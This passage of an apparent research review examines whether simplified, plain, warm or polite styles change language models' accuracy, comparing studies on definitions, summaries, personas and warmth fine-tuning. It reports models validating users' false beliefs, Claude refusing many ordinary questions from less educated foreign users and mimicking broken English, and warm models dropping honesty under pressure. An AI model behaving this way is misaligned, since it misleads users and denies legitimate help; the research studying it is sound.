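| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.1% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% | 22.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 68.6% | 25.5% | 2.0% |

The prompt for a five-year-old doesn't mention a definition, so part of that drop may come from asking for something different. Parents explaining "bat" to a small child rarely start by listing its meanings. The drop for simple language is harder to explain this way, because that prompt differs from the ordinary one only in the words "in simple language".

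The researchers also tested words in Arabic, English, French, Russian and Chinese, using a looser measure that counted responses that gave more than one meaning or acknowledged that others existed. The prompts generally ranked in the same order in all five languages, except that two Llama models did better in Chinese with the simple prompt than with the ordinary one.

Simple language doesn't require these omissions. When the researchers added the reminder "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning", the share of explanations for a five-year-old that were complete rose from 16% or less to between 30% and 59%. Llama 4 Maverick's simple definitions were complete 78% of the time with the reminder, nearly as often as its ordinary ones were without it. Only GPT-4o mini's ordinary definitions became less complete when the reminder was added.

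Training also made definitions more complete. Ellinger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with Direct Preference Optimization on 116 pairs of definitions, with one definition in each pair more complete than the other. All the training prompts asked for simple language. On 98 words outside the training data, completeness rose from 50% to 76% in simple language and from 80% to 91% in ordinary definitions, but only from 5% to 19% in explanations for a five-year-old. The simple definitions also became about one school grade harder to read. The researchers did not test the model on words with a single meaning, where it might warn readers about other meanings that don't exist.

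Ellinger and colleagues did not check whether the definitions were true, so their experiment can't detect distortion or entanglement.

Leaving statements out of an answer doesn't necessarily make it less factually reliable, and can make it more so. An answer with nine true statements and one false one is 90% reliable. A shorter version that drops the false statement and five of the true ones is 100% reliable, though less informative.

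Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports a case where shorter answers were more accurate. On 7.7% of 1,485 benchmark problems, large models did worse than small ones, which Hakim attributes to long-winded answers that introduced errors. Requiring brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points. However, the large models had already done badly on these problems, so their results on some of the problems would probably have improved on any second attempt.

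### Whether the answer is plainer at all

Readers seem to want simpler answers to leave some information out. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly from scientific backgrounds, a chat interface with a slider that made the answers more or less complex. As they turned the complexity down, all 16 wanted less jargon and 13 wanted less information.

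The models were not very good at adjusting their answers to the reader's level. The researchers had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled jargon best, but its jargon increased at every step for only 46% of the questions. The amount of information increased at every step for 33%. Length was much more predictable. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers got longer at every step for 99% of the questions. A request for a simpler answer will therefore usually produce a shorter one, which may not be plainer.

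The levels in that experiment were close together, but models also miss the intended level when the levels are far apart. In *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote explanations of questions such as why leaves change colour, for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Raters who did not know the intended level guessed it correctly for only about half of the explanations, and they judged most of them to suit high school. For explanations that the researchers had picked from websites, the raters were right 79% of the time.

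Anyone comparing the accuracy of plain and technical answers should therefore first measure how much the answers differ in style. If the styles are similar, equal accuracy is not evidence against entanglement.

### Simplified abstracts

Medical researchers often give a model a technical text and ask for a plain version. In *Making Knowledge Accessible*, Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral Small 3 and Qwen 2.5 32B on 750 biomedical abstracts that human experts had rewritten for the public. They instructed the models to work sentence by sentence and not to summarise.

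Even so, the models' versions were about 16% shorter than the originals, while the experts' versions were 9% longer. The models also simplified vocabulary less. A formula that counts unfamiliar words put the experts' versions at about a ninth-grade level and the models' at about a twelfth-grade level, but formulas based on sentence length and syllables rated the models' versions as slightly easier.

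The researchers measured accuracy mainly with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the words in two texts. Mistral scored 0.91, the same as the experts, and Qwen scored 0.89. But BERTScore measures similarity to the original, not truth. A correct explanation in different words may resemble the original less than a sentence that has lost the word "not". The score therefore doesn't distinguish between the three kinds of loss.

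One result suggests that omission was a large part of it. The more a model shortened an abstract, the less similar its version was to the original. The correlation between length and similarity was 0.6 for the models but only 0.2 for the experts.

### Summaries that claim too much

The best evidence of distortion comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles to check whether the conclusions had become broader. Suppose a drug reduced pain in 60% of the patients in a trial. Summarizing this as "the drug reduces pain" drops the percentage and changes the past tense to the present, so the result now seems to apply to everyone. Summarizing it as "doctors should prescribe the drug" turns a finding into advice.

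Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. The odds were about 9 times as high for GPT-4o and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B, but summaries by three Claude models and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

GPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts contained broad conclusions more often when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Twenty of the 100 original abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries when the prompt simply asked for a summary and 80 with the added instruction. Among the models whose temperature the researchers could control, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

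A writer can be brief without overgeneralising, since changing "reduced" to "reduces" makes a claim broader but no shorter. For the same medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broad their conclusions were, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

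However, a broad conclusion isn't always false. Like the research on press releases, Peters and Chin-Yee's study compared summaries with the original paper, and other evidence might support the wider claim. The prompts also asked for ordinary summaries, and the study did not compare plain summaries with technical ones, so the models may overgeneralise just as much when they write for specialists.

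### Telling a model to be a layperson

Questions with fixed answers are useful for looking for entanglement, because leaving out detail can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) told models to be, for example, a world-class physics expert, a layperson, a young child or a toddler, then asked them difficult academic questions of this kind. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports nearly 200 PhD-level questions and another 300 of similar difficulty.

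The expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, and the personas with little knowledge often reduced it. According to Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary of the research, the toddler persona consistently reduced accuracy, while the layperson persona's effect varied by model.

This may not be entanglement, because the prompts asked the models to be ignorant as well as to speak differently. One described the model as "a layperson with no special training in this subject". A model convincingly playing a toddler should get physics questions wrong, even though it should answer them correctly when writing for toddlers. The layperson persona did not consistently lower accuracy even though it told the models to know less, so asking only for plain prose would probably do less harm.

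Results are even less consistent when models play students. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) reports that telling Llama 2 13B to answer 12th-grade questions at that grade level raised its mathematics score from the 49th percentile of real students to the 67th, but lowered its reading score from the 81st to the 59th. Other models' scores, including o3-mini's, hardly changed. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) describes a similar test on models including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Telling the models to be students of low, medium or high proficiency changed most models' accuracy only slightly.

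### Predicting truth from style

In *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) made an early attempt to connect style with truth in models' own writing. They measured 220 linguistic features of answers from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and trained classifiers to predict from the stylistic features alone whether an answer was truthful. They call the results promising but caution that the dataset was small.

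Style can predict truth across a set of answers without being entangled with it. Topic alone could produce this correlation if a model wrote longer answers on the subjects it knew better, as in the invented table of settled and disputed topics.

### Which experiments can separate the causes

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Loss it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ellinger and colleagues | Meanings given or acknowledged | Omission |
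| Panigrahi and August | Jargon, information and length | Omission |
| Githinji and colleagues | Similarity to the original text | All three, mixed together |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Breadth of conclusions | Distortion, but not whether plain style causes it |
| Basil and colleagues | Correct answers to fixed questions | Entanglement, mixed with playing a role |

None of these experiments isolates entanglement. A better experiment would have the model write an explanation in either technical or accessible prose, then give a short factual answer on a separate line. The explanation has to come first so that its style can influence the answer.

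With this order, though, a plain explanation that skips steps may lead to a wrong answer simply because it is short, since models often work out an answer as they write. The experimenter would need to keep the explanations about equally long or add a condition with short technical explanations.

The experiment would also have to be large. If a model is right about 80% of the time and answers 500 questions once in each style, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take roughly 3,000 questions. These figures assume that the two sets of answers are independent. Comparing the two answers to each question would somewhat reduce the number of questions needed.

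### When the user writes plainly

Models also adjust to the person asking. If someone writes informally or makes mistakes in English, the model may reply in a similar style, and the reply may be worse even though they didn't ask for plain language.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described "Alexei", who comes "from small village in Russia" and has had little schooling. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were significantly less accurate when the biography described a user with less education or a non-native speaker than when there was no biography.

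Alexei's biography differs from the neuroscientist's in register, education, nationality and hobbies, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies in very similar language that differed only in education. The results on SciQ were as follows.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
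| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4's score barely changed. Llama 3's score fell with every biography, including those of educated users, so the extra text itself may have lowered it. Claude's score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user. Because the biographies were worded so similarly, the cause was presumably the details about the user rather than the writing style.

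Claude lost some points by refusing to answer rather than by making errors. Across the main experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In other cases it answered as if it were the user. Asked about investing, it replied in broken English that people in its village did not worry about such things. But it also told Alexei that "Bar graph is right answer", which was correct, so its answers in crudely imitated English were not always wrong.

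Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on current models. In the closest recent work, *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens tested 34 open models on writing tasks such as drafting messages and summaries. They had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, rated from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation).

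The responses did not repeat the users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but they tended to mirror weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Each extra point on one of the fluency scales was associated with a response quality score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

Zhou and colleagues call this a test of correctness, but another model rated the overall quality of the responses and nobody checked facts. That model's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.55, and it may have rated fluent prose higher just for being fluent. The instructions for the lowest level of content also called for vague or off-topic ideas, and it isn't surprising that a vague request gets a worse response.

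A model may also simplify its answer because of something the user mentions in passing. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 500 questions, many of them at graduate level, with and without a statement that the user had a disability. One model explained the Higgs boson with equations, but when the user said they were blind and used a screen reader, it switched to metaphors such as an "invisible medium" and dropped nearly all the mathematics, although screen readers can read properly formatted equations aloud.

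It is unclear how common this is. The researchers' index of lost content averaged 0.34 on a 0-to-1 scale, but its main components count reductions in technical content and ignore increases. Two ordinary answers to the same question would therefore also score above zero, because they never match exactly. The answers became 0.9 of a school grade easier to read, according to a formula whose score can move in either direction. These findings concern omissions, and the researchers did not test whether the simpler answers contained more errors.

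### Polite and rude questions

Politeness is an easier feature of the user's register to test, because an experimenter can change it by adding a phrase to the question. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions.

The accuracy gap between rude and polite prompts mostly disappeared when the researchers tested it again. In a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones on the same questions. The researchers then tested four models on 570 MMLU questions and added prompts that flattered or threatened the model.

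| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Ordinary politeness made little difference to any of the models. The two small models did much worse with some of the extreme prompts, but those prompts also put several sentences of irrelevant praise or abuse before the question, and the experiment did not include neutral text of the same length for comparison.

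*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conclusion for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Rude prompts significantly lowered the GPT and Llama models' accuracy on a few humanities subjects, but the effects were mostly no longer significant when the researchers pooled the subjects.

The models in these experiments were told to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Because the user's tone varied but the models wrote no prose, the results can't show whether a model makes more mistakes when its own writing is friendly or casual.

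## What fine-tuning for warmth does to accuracy

The experiments with prompts don't settle whether fine-tuning a model toward a style also changes its accuracy. The main evidence that it does is the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which five models made more errors after training for warmth. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control missing from that experiment and concluded that most of the loss in accuracy comes from the training conversations rather than the warmth.

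### Making a model warmer

People who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, so Ibrahim and colleagues expected that in the text models learn from, "linguistic patterns associated with perceived warmth will co-occur with such accommodating behaviours". Under this hypothesis, a model trained to produce those patterns should also become more accommodating, and therefore less accurate when the right answer contradicts the user. The hypothesis does not assume that friendly text contains more mistakes.

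The researchers took their training data from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They filtered out unsuitable material, sorted the rest into six types (such as factual questions, coding and requests for advice) and sampled equally from each, which left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 responses. GPT-4o, told to keep the facts the same, then rewrote every response to be warmer, and the researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

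*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the full instructions given to GPT-4o. It was told to express empathy, reassure users and validate their feelings, but also to write in a relaxed, informal style with contractions and an inclusive "we". The fine-tuned models therefore learned to be informal as well as warm, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The experiment also doesn't test accessible prose, because GPT-4o was told to preserve the technical content.

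The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. They measured warmth with a score based on how much more probable a text is after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues later found that this score matched people's judgments of which of two responses was more empathetic only 31% of the time. This matters less because human raters also judged the fine-tuned models to be warmer.

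The test questions came from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if someone were asking about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and similar false claims). The researchers used 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has only 125. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked each answer against a key.

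### How many more errors

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for the model and the question set. This was a large relative change, since the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the question set.

Some of the errors are odd. When the researchers asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small thanked the user for a correction the user had not made, then named John Swinney instead of Alex Salmond. The warm GPT-4o named World War II as the deadliest war the United States did not take part in, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

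Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness to the model made no significant difference.

In another set of prompts, the user stated a false belief, for example that the capital of France is London. Warm models then made 11 points more errors than the originals. In the preprint, the gap was already 7.6 points when the user stated no belief, averaged over the same range of personal remarks. The false belief therefore added about 3.4 points, so sycophancy toward that belief doesn't explain most of the gap.

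### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstract of the *Nature* article gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points. None of the four question sets shows an average increase that large, and neither does the overall figure of 7.43. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe the warm chatbots as up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. (The 40% appears to be a relative increase, since 11 points is roughly two-fifths of the original models' error rate on those questions.)

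Tables in the preprint show where the larger losses occurred. These are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets:

| Model | Plain question | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | −0.3 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
| Llama-70B | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
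| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points of accuracy, and Llama-8B lost almost none. The loss of about 30 points comes from a single model answering users who expressed sadness and stated a false belief. The researchers tested 90 combinations of model, personal remark and stated belief. Accuracy fell by 10 points or more in about a third of them, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B.

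The average for sadness also combines opposite effects. Sadness made the gap much wider in Qwen-32B and both Llama models but narrower in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. For someone asking an ordinary question, 7 points is therefore a fairer summary than 10 to 30, though that average covers a range from roughly 0 to 15.

GPT-4o was the most accurate model before fine-tuning and had one of the smaller losses in accuracy. Its error rate on plain questions still rose by about half, from about 8% to 12%.

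### Checks on knowledge, length and grading

Ibrahim and colleagues considered several other explanations, including that fine-tuning had simply damaged the models. In that case, the models should have done worse at everything, but their scores on the MMLU exam questions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mostly stayed within about 3 points of the originals. The exception was Llama-8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. GPT-4o's MMLU score also fell slightly, from 84.3% to 82.2%, and Qwen-32B's rose by about a point. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

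Llama-8B reversed the general pattern, losing accuracy on multiple-choice exams but not on plain free-text questions. The test format may be part of the reason. Cheung and Yang (2026) avoided multiple-choice safety tests in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* because, they say, training for warmth makes models worse at following the format.

Response length explained little of the increase in errors. Warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, and longer responses tended to contain fewer errors. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found that the error rate rose by 6.99 points.

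GPT-4o's grades agreed with those of two human raters 90% and 86% of the time. Separate agreement rates for warm and original answers would reveal whether tone biased the grading, but the preprint does not report them. However, GPT-4o was instructed to accept an answer if any part of it matched the key, so a friendly preamble should not have led it to mark a correct answer wrong.

The researchers left refusals out of the analysis except on Disinfo, which may have made the gap look slightly too large. On MedQA, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 prompts and the warm version only 50, with a similar drop for Llama-8B. If the questions the original models refused were harder than average, the warm models were scored on harder questions overall. This could account for at most a few points of the gap, and only on MedQA, because the other models refused few medical questions before or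 after training.

### Cold training and warm instructions

The most informative check was to train models to be cold. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o produce direct, concise and emotionally neutral versions of the same conversations, then fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the model and the kind of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Their error rates were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

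The researchers also tried asking for warmth without any training, through a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation). The preprint gives these accuracies on plain questions for the two open models:

| Model | Original | Warm training | Cold training | Warm system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 78% | 74% | 85% | 83% |
| Qwen-32B | 83% | 73% | 81% | 79% |

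The warm system prompt made Qwen-32B less accurate and Llama-70B more accurate. When the user also stated a false belief, the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 9 points and hardly changed Llama-70B's. Instructions to be warm evidently don't always have the same effect on accuracy.

The cold models are strong evidence that something about the rewriting affects accuracy. In these two open models, warm and cold training used the same conversations and settings, yet the warm models ended up 8 to 12 points less accurate. GPT-4o is a weaker comparison because its cold training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate, which controls how much each update changes a model's parameters. Mistakes that GPT-4o introduced while making the responses warmer probably didn't cause the gap. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most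 such mistakes would have ended up in both sets.

But training on cold answers may itself have improved Llama-70B, because the rewriting instructions asked for concise, direct answers. The gap between the warm and cold models therefore combines any harm from warmth with any benefit from directness. Isolating the effect of warmth would have required a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone.

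### A control with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues supplied that control. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The no-tone version kept ChatGPT's original responses. For the warm version, a model rewrote those responses using Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The adaptive version matched the tone to the request: direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm when the user had made a mistake, professional for medical, legal and safety matters, and warm for emotional support.

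They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3. The no-tone control makes it possible to divide the total change in accuracy into two parts:

warm − original = (no-tone − original) + (warm − no-tone).

The part in the first brackets is the effect of training on ShareGPT at all, and the other part is what the warm rewriting adds. In percentage points, the results on the three question-answering sets that both research groups used were:

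| Model | Test | Effect of ShareGPT | Added by warmth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TruthfulQA | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Llama | MedQA | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Qwen3 | TruthfulQA | −9 | +3 | −6 |
| Qwen3 | TriviaQA | −5 | −4 | −9 |
| Qwen3 | MedQA | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| DeepSeek | TruthfulQA | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| DeepSeek | TriviaQA | −14 | +9 | −5 |
| DeepSeek | MedQA | −10 | +1 | −9 |

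The no-tone models lost 6.3 points on average and the warm models 5.9, so warm rewriting did not add to the average loss from training on ordinary ShareGPT responses. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 lost 4 points more than the no-tone versions, but with 500 questions a gap of that size could be due to chance. DeepSeek's no-tone version lost 9 points more than its warm version, a gap too large to dismiss as chance.

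Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model is fine-tuned on and the tasks it is tested on. ShareGPT consists of conversations, often several turns long, while the tests consist of single questions about facts, reasoning and specialist knowledge. A model may lose some of its ability on the tests as it adjusts to the conversations. The effect was largest in DeepSeek, whose GSM8K score fell from 82% to 55% after no-tone training. DeepSeek had learned to reason at length before answering, and the old ChatGPT responses contain no such reasoning, so training on them probably weakened this tendency.

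The no-tone control is flawed because it differs from the warm and adaptive versions in who wrote the final text as well as in tone. Its responses are ChatGPT's originals, from a 2023 dataset, whereas a language model rewrote every response in the other two versions. Shi and colleagues don't name the model that rewrote the ShareGPT responses or report whether the rewrites were more accurate or better organised than the originals. If they were, that could have offset some of the harm from warmth. A neutral rewrite by the same model would have been a fairer control.

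In this experiment, the adaptive models lost an average of 5.8 points of factual accuracy on the same nine comparisons. They did better than the warm models on MASK, which tests whether a model pressured to assert falsehoods will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. One item asks for a persuasive article arguing that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. The adaptive models scored 68% to 72% on honesty, compared with 42% to 65% for the warm models. Warm training still led to higher scores than no-tone training in all three models.

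### Training data that resembles the tests

If a mismatch between training data and tests causes the damage, better-matched data should do less damage. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 prompts from ten sources that covered mathematics, logic, medicine, law, safety, mistaken users and emotional support. GPT-4o answered each prompt twice, once with the uniform warmth instructions and once in a tone chosen for the prompt's source. About 40% of these adaptive answers were direct, 29% professional, 17% warm and 15% firm.

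Training a model on warm answers doesn't have to make it worse at answering factual questions. Llama's scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA did not change after it was trained on uniformly warm answers. DeepSeek lost 2 points on MedQA and nothing on the other two, and no Qwen3 score fell by more than 3 points.

It is less clear that the match between data and tests was the reason. This dataset was less than a third the size of the ShareGPT one, so the models also had much less training, which should do less damage whatever the data. The prompts included questions from MedQA's own training set, which could have raised scores on that test and hidden a loss. (They included none from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, where the scores also held up.)

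The models may also not have become much warmer, which would make the small change in accuracy less reassuring. On CounselBench, which rates empathy in answers to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, the task-aligned warm models' scores changed by +0.14 for Llama, +0.09 for DeepSeek and −0.39 for Qwen3. Warm training on ShareGPT had raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. Other evaluators, most of them built for the purpose, rated the warm models the most empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons, though some margins were tiny.

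Honesty under pressure did suffer. Uniform warmth lowered the MASK score in all three models, and adaptive tone gave a higher score than uniform warmth in each:

| Model | Original | Uniform warmth | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Shi and colleagues did not train a no-tone model on these prompts, so the fall from the original scores could be a side effect of fine-tuning unrelated to warmth. The difference between uniform warmth and adaptive tone is better evidence, because GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers to the same prompts. But the adaptive data included firm replies to mistaken users, and a firm reply may contradict a user where a warm one would not. The models may therefore have learned when to disagree as well as how to sound.

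Adaptive tone had no advantage on factual questions. Uniform warmth matched or beat it on TruthfulQA and MedQA in every model, while the results on TriviaQA were mixed.

### Warmth without fine-tuning

The same paper contains evidence against putting all the blame on training data. Before fine-tuning anything, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B eight different system prompts. Some asked for increasing amounts of empathy, and one reproduced Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt. Three others allowed warmth only where it suited the question, or told the model never to let it affect accuracy. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of them:

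| System prompt | GPT-4o mini: TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | Llama: TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no warmth | 82.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.0 |
| Moderate empathy | 82.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 53.0 |
| Extreme empathy | 81.1 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 51.6 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt | 80.9 | 62.0 | 73.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 42.6 |
| Warm only for emotional topics | 83.3 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 79.5 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
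| Accuracy first, then warmth | 85.3 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 58.6 |

Llama lost 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA with Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt. Nobody had fine-tuned the model, so distribution shift in the training data can't be the cause. However, moderate empathy lowered its scores very little, and every warm prompt improved its score on TriviaQA.

GPT-4o mini lost 11 points on TriviaQA with the same prompt, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that exact-match scoring could have rejected correct answers that the model paraphrased.

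Telling a model to be accurate as well as warm seems to improve its factual accuracy more than it reduces its tendency to agree with users. The accuracy-first prompt improved the TruthfulQA scores of both GPT-4o mini and Llama. But on questions about philosophy, politics and language research, GPT-4o mini still chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 89% of the time, and Llama 77%. These questions are mostly matters of opinion, so agreeing with the user isn't necessarily an error.

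Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make one model, Qwen2.5-7B, more empathetic. A judge model scored its responses mainly for empathy, with smaller terms for general quality and length. Its CounselBench rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its scores fell from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 26% to 20% on MASK, while its TruthfulQA score did not change and its MedQA score rose by 2 points. This was a single run without a comparison model trained on another reward, so, as with the original experiment, it is unclear how much of the loss would have followed from further training of any kind.

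### Emotional questions

Both research groups tested what happens when the user is upset. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called EMOFACT by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 test items, which gave 13,312 variants. They tested Llama and DeepSeek on it before and after task-aligned training.

The warm models were no more sensitive to emotion than the originals. On TriviaQA, the added emotion lowered accuracy by 4 points in the original Llama and 5 in the warm one, and by 4 points in the original DeepSeek and 1 in the warm one. TruthfulQA scores barely changed. On a test of medical reasoning, the original Llama fell from 43% to 29%, while the warm Llama fell only from 53% to 49%.

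Nearly all of the original Llama's drop in accuracy on medical reasoning occurred when the emotional sentence came after the question. Its accuracy was 17% in that order and 42% when the sentence came first. It sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead, which is a failure to answer rather than a medical error. MASK scores improved with emotional wording in all six models.

These results don't fit well with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that sadness widens the gap between warm and original models. But EMOFACT used the task-aligned models, whose warmth had changed little by some measures. Shi and colleagues did not report results for the models trained on warm ShareGPT responses, which would have been the closer comparison.

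Emotional wording seems to have little effect on ordinary models' accuracy on most factual questions. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) reports that adding anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement to prompts changed accuracy by roughly 2% or less. Sadness also had little effect on Ibrahim and colleagues' original models. The sensitivity appeared only after warm training, and only in three of the five models.

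### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B. It lost 0.3 points on plain questions after Ibrahim and colleagues' warm training, and 9 points on TruthfulQA, 6 on TriviaQA and 3 on MedQA after Shi and colleagues' warm training on ShareGPT. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, though they made one pass through the data instead of two. Their training probably reduced accuracy more, whatever the tone. The large losses in their no-tone models therefore don't show that the same thing happened in the original experiment.

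The tests also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer in free text, so a model could write several warm sentences before answering. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA and exact matching for TriviaQA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Ibrahim and colleagues also found little change in four of their five models. To that extent, the two papers agree that warm training has little effect on a model's choice among given options. They conflict over free-text answers, which Shi and colleagues hardly tested for factual accuracy.

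Format can greatly change a score. The original Llama-3.1-8B solved 77% of GSM8K problems in Ibrahim and colleagues' test, which told it to reason step by step, but 39% in Shi and colleagues' test. A GSM8K item that Shi and colleagues print asks for the final answer as a bare number in a fixed format. The same model reached 65% with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning.

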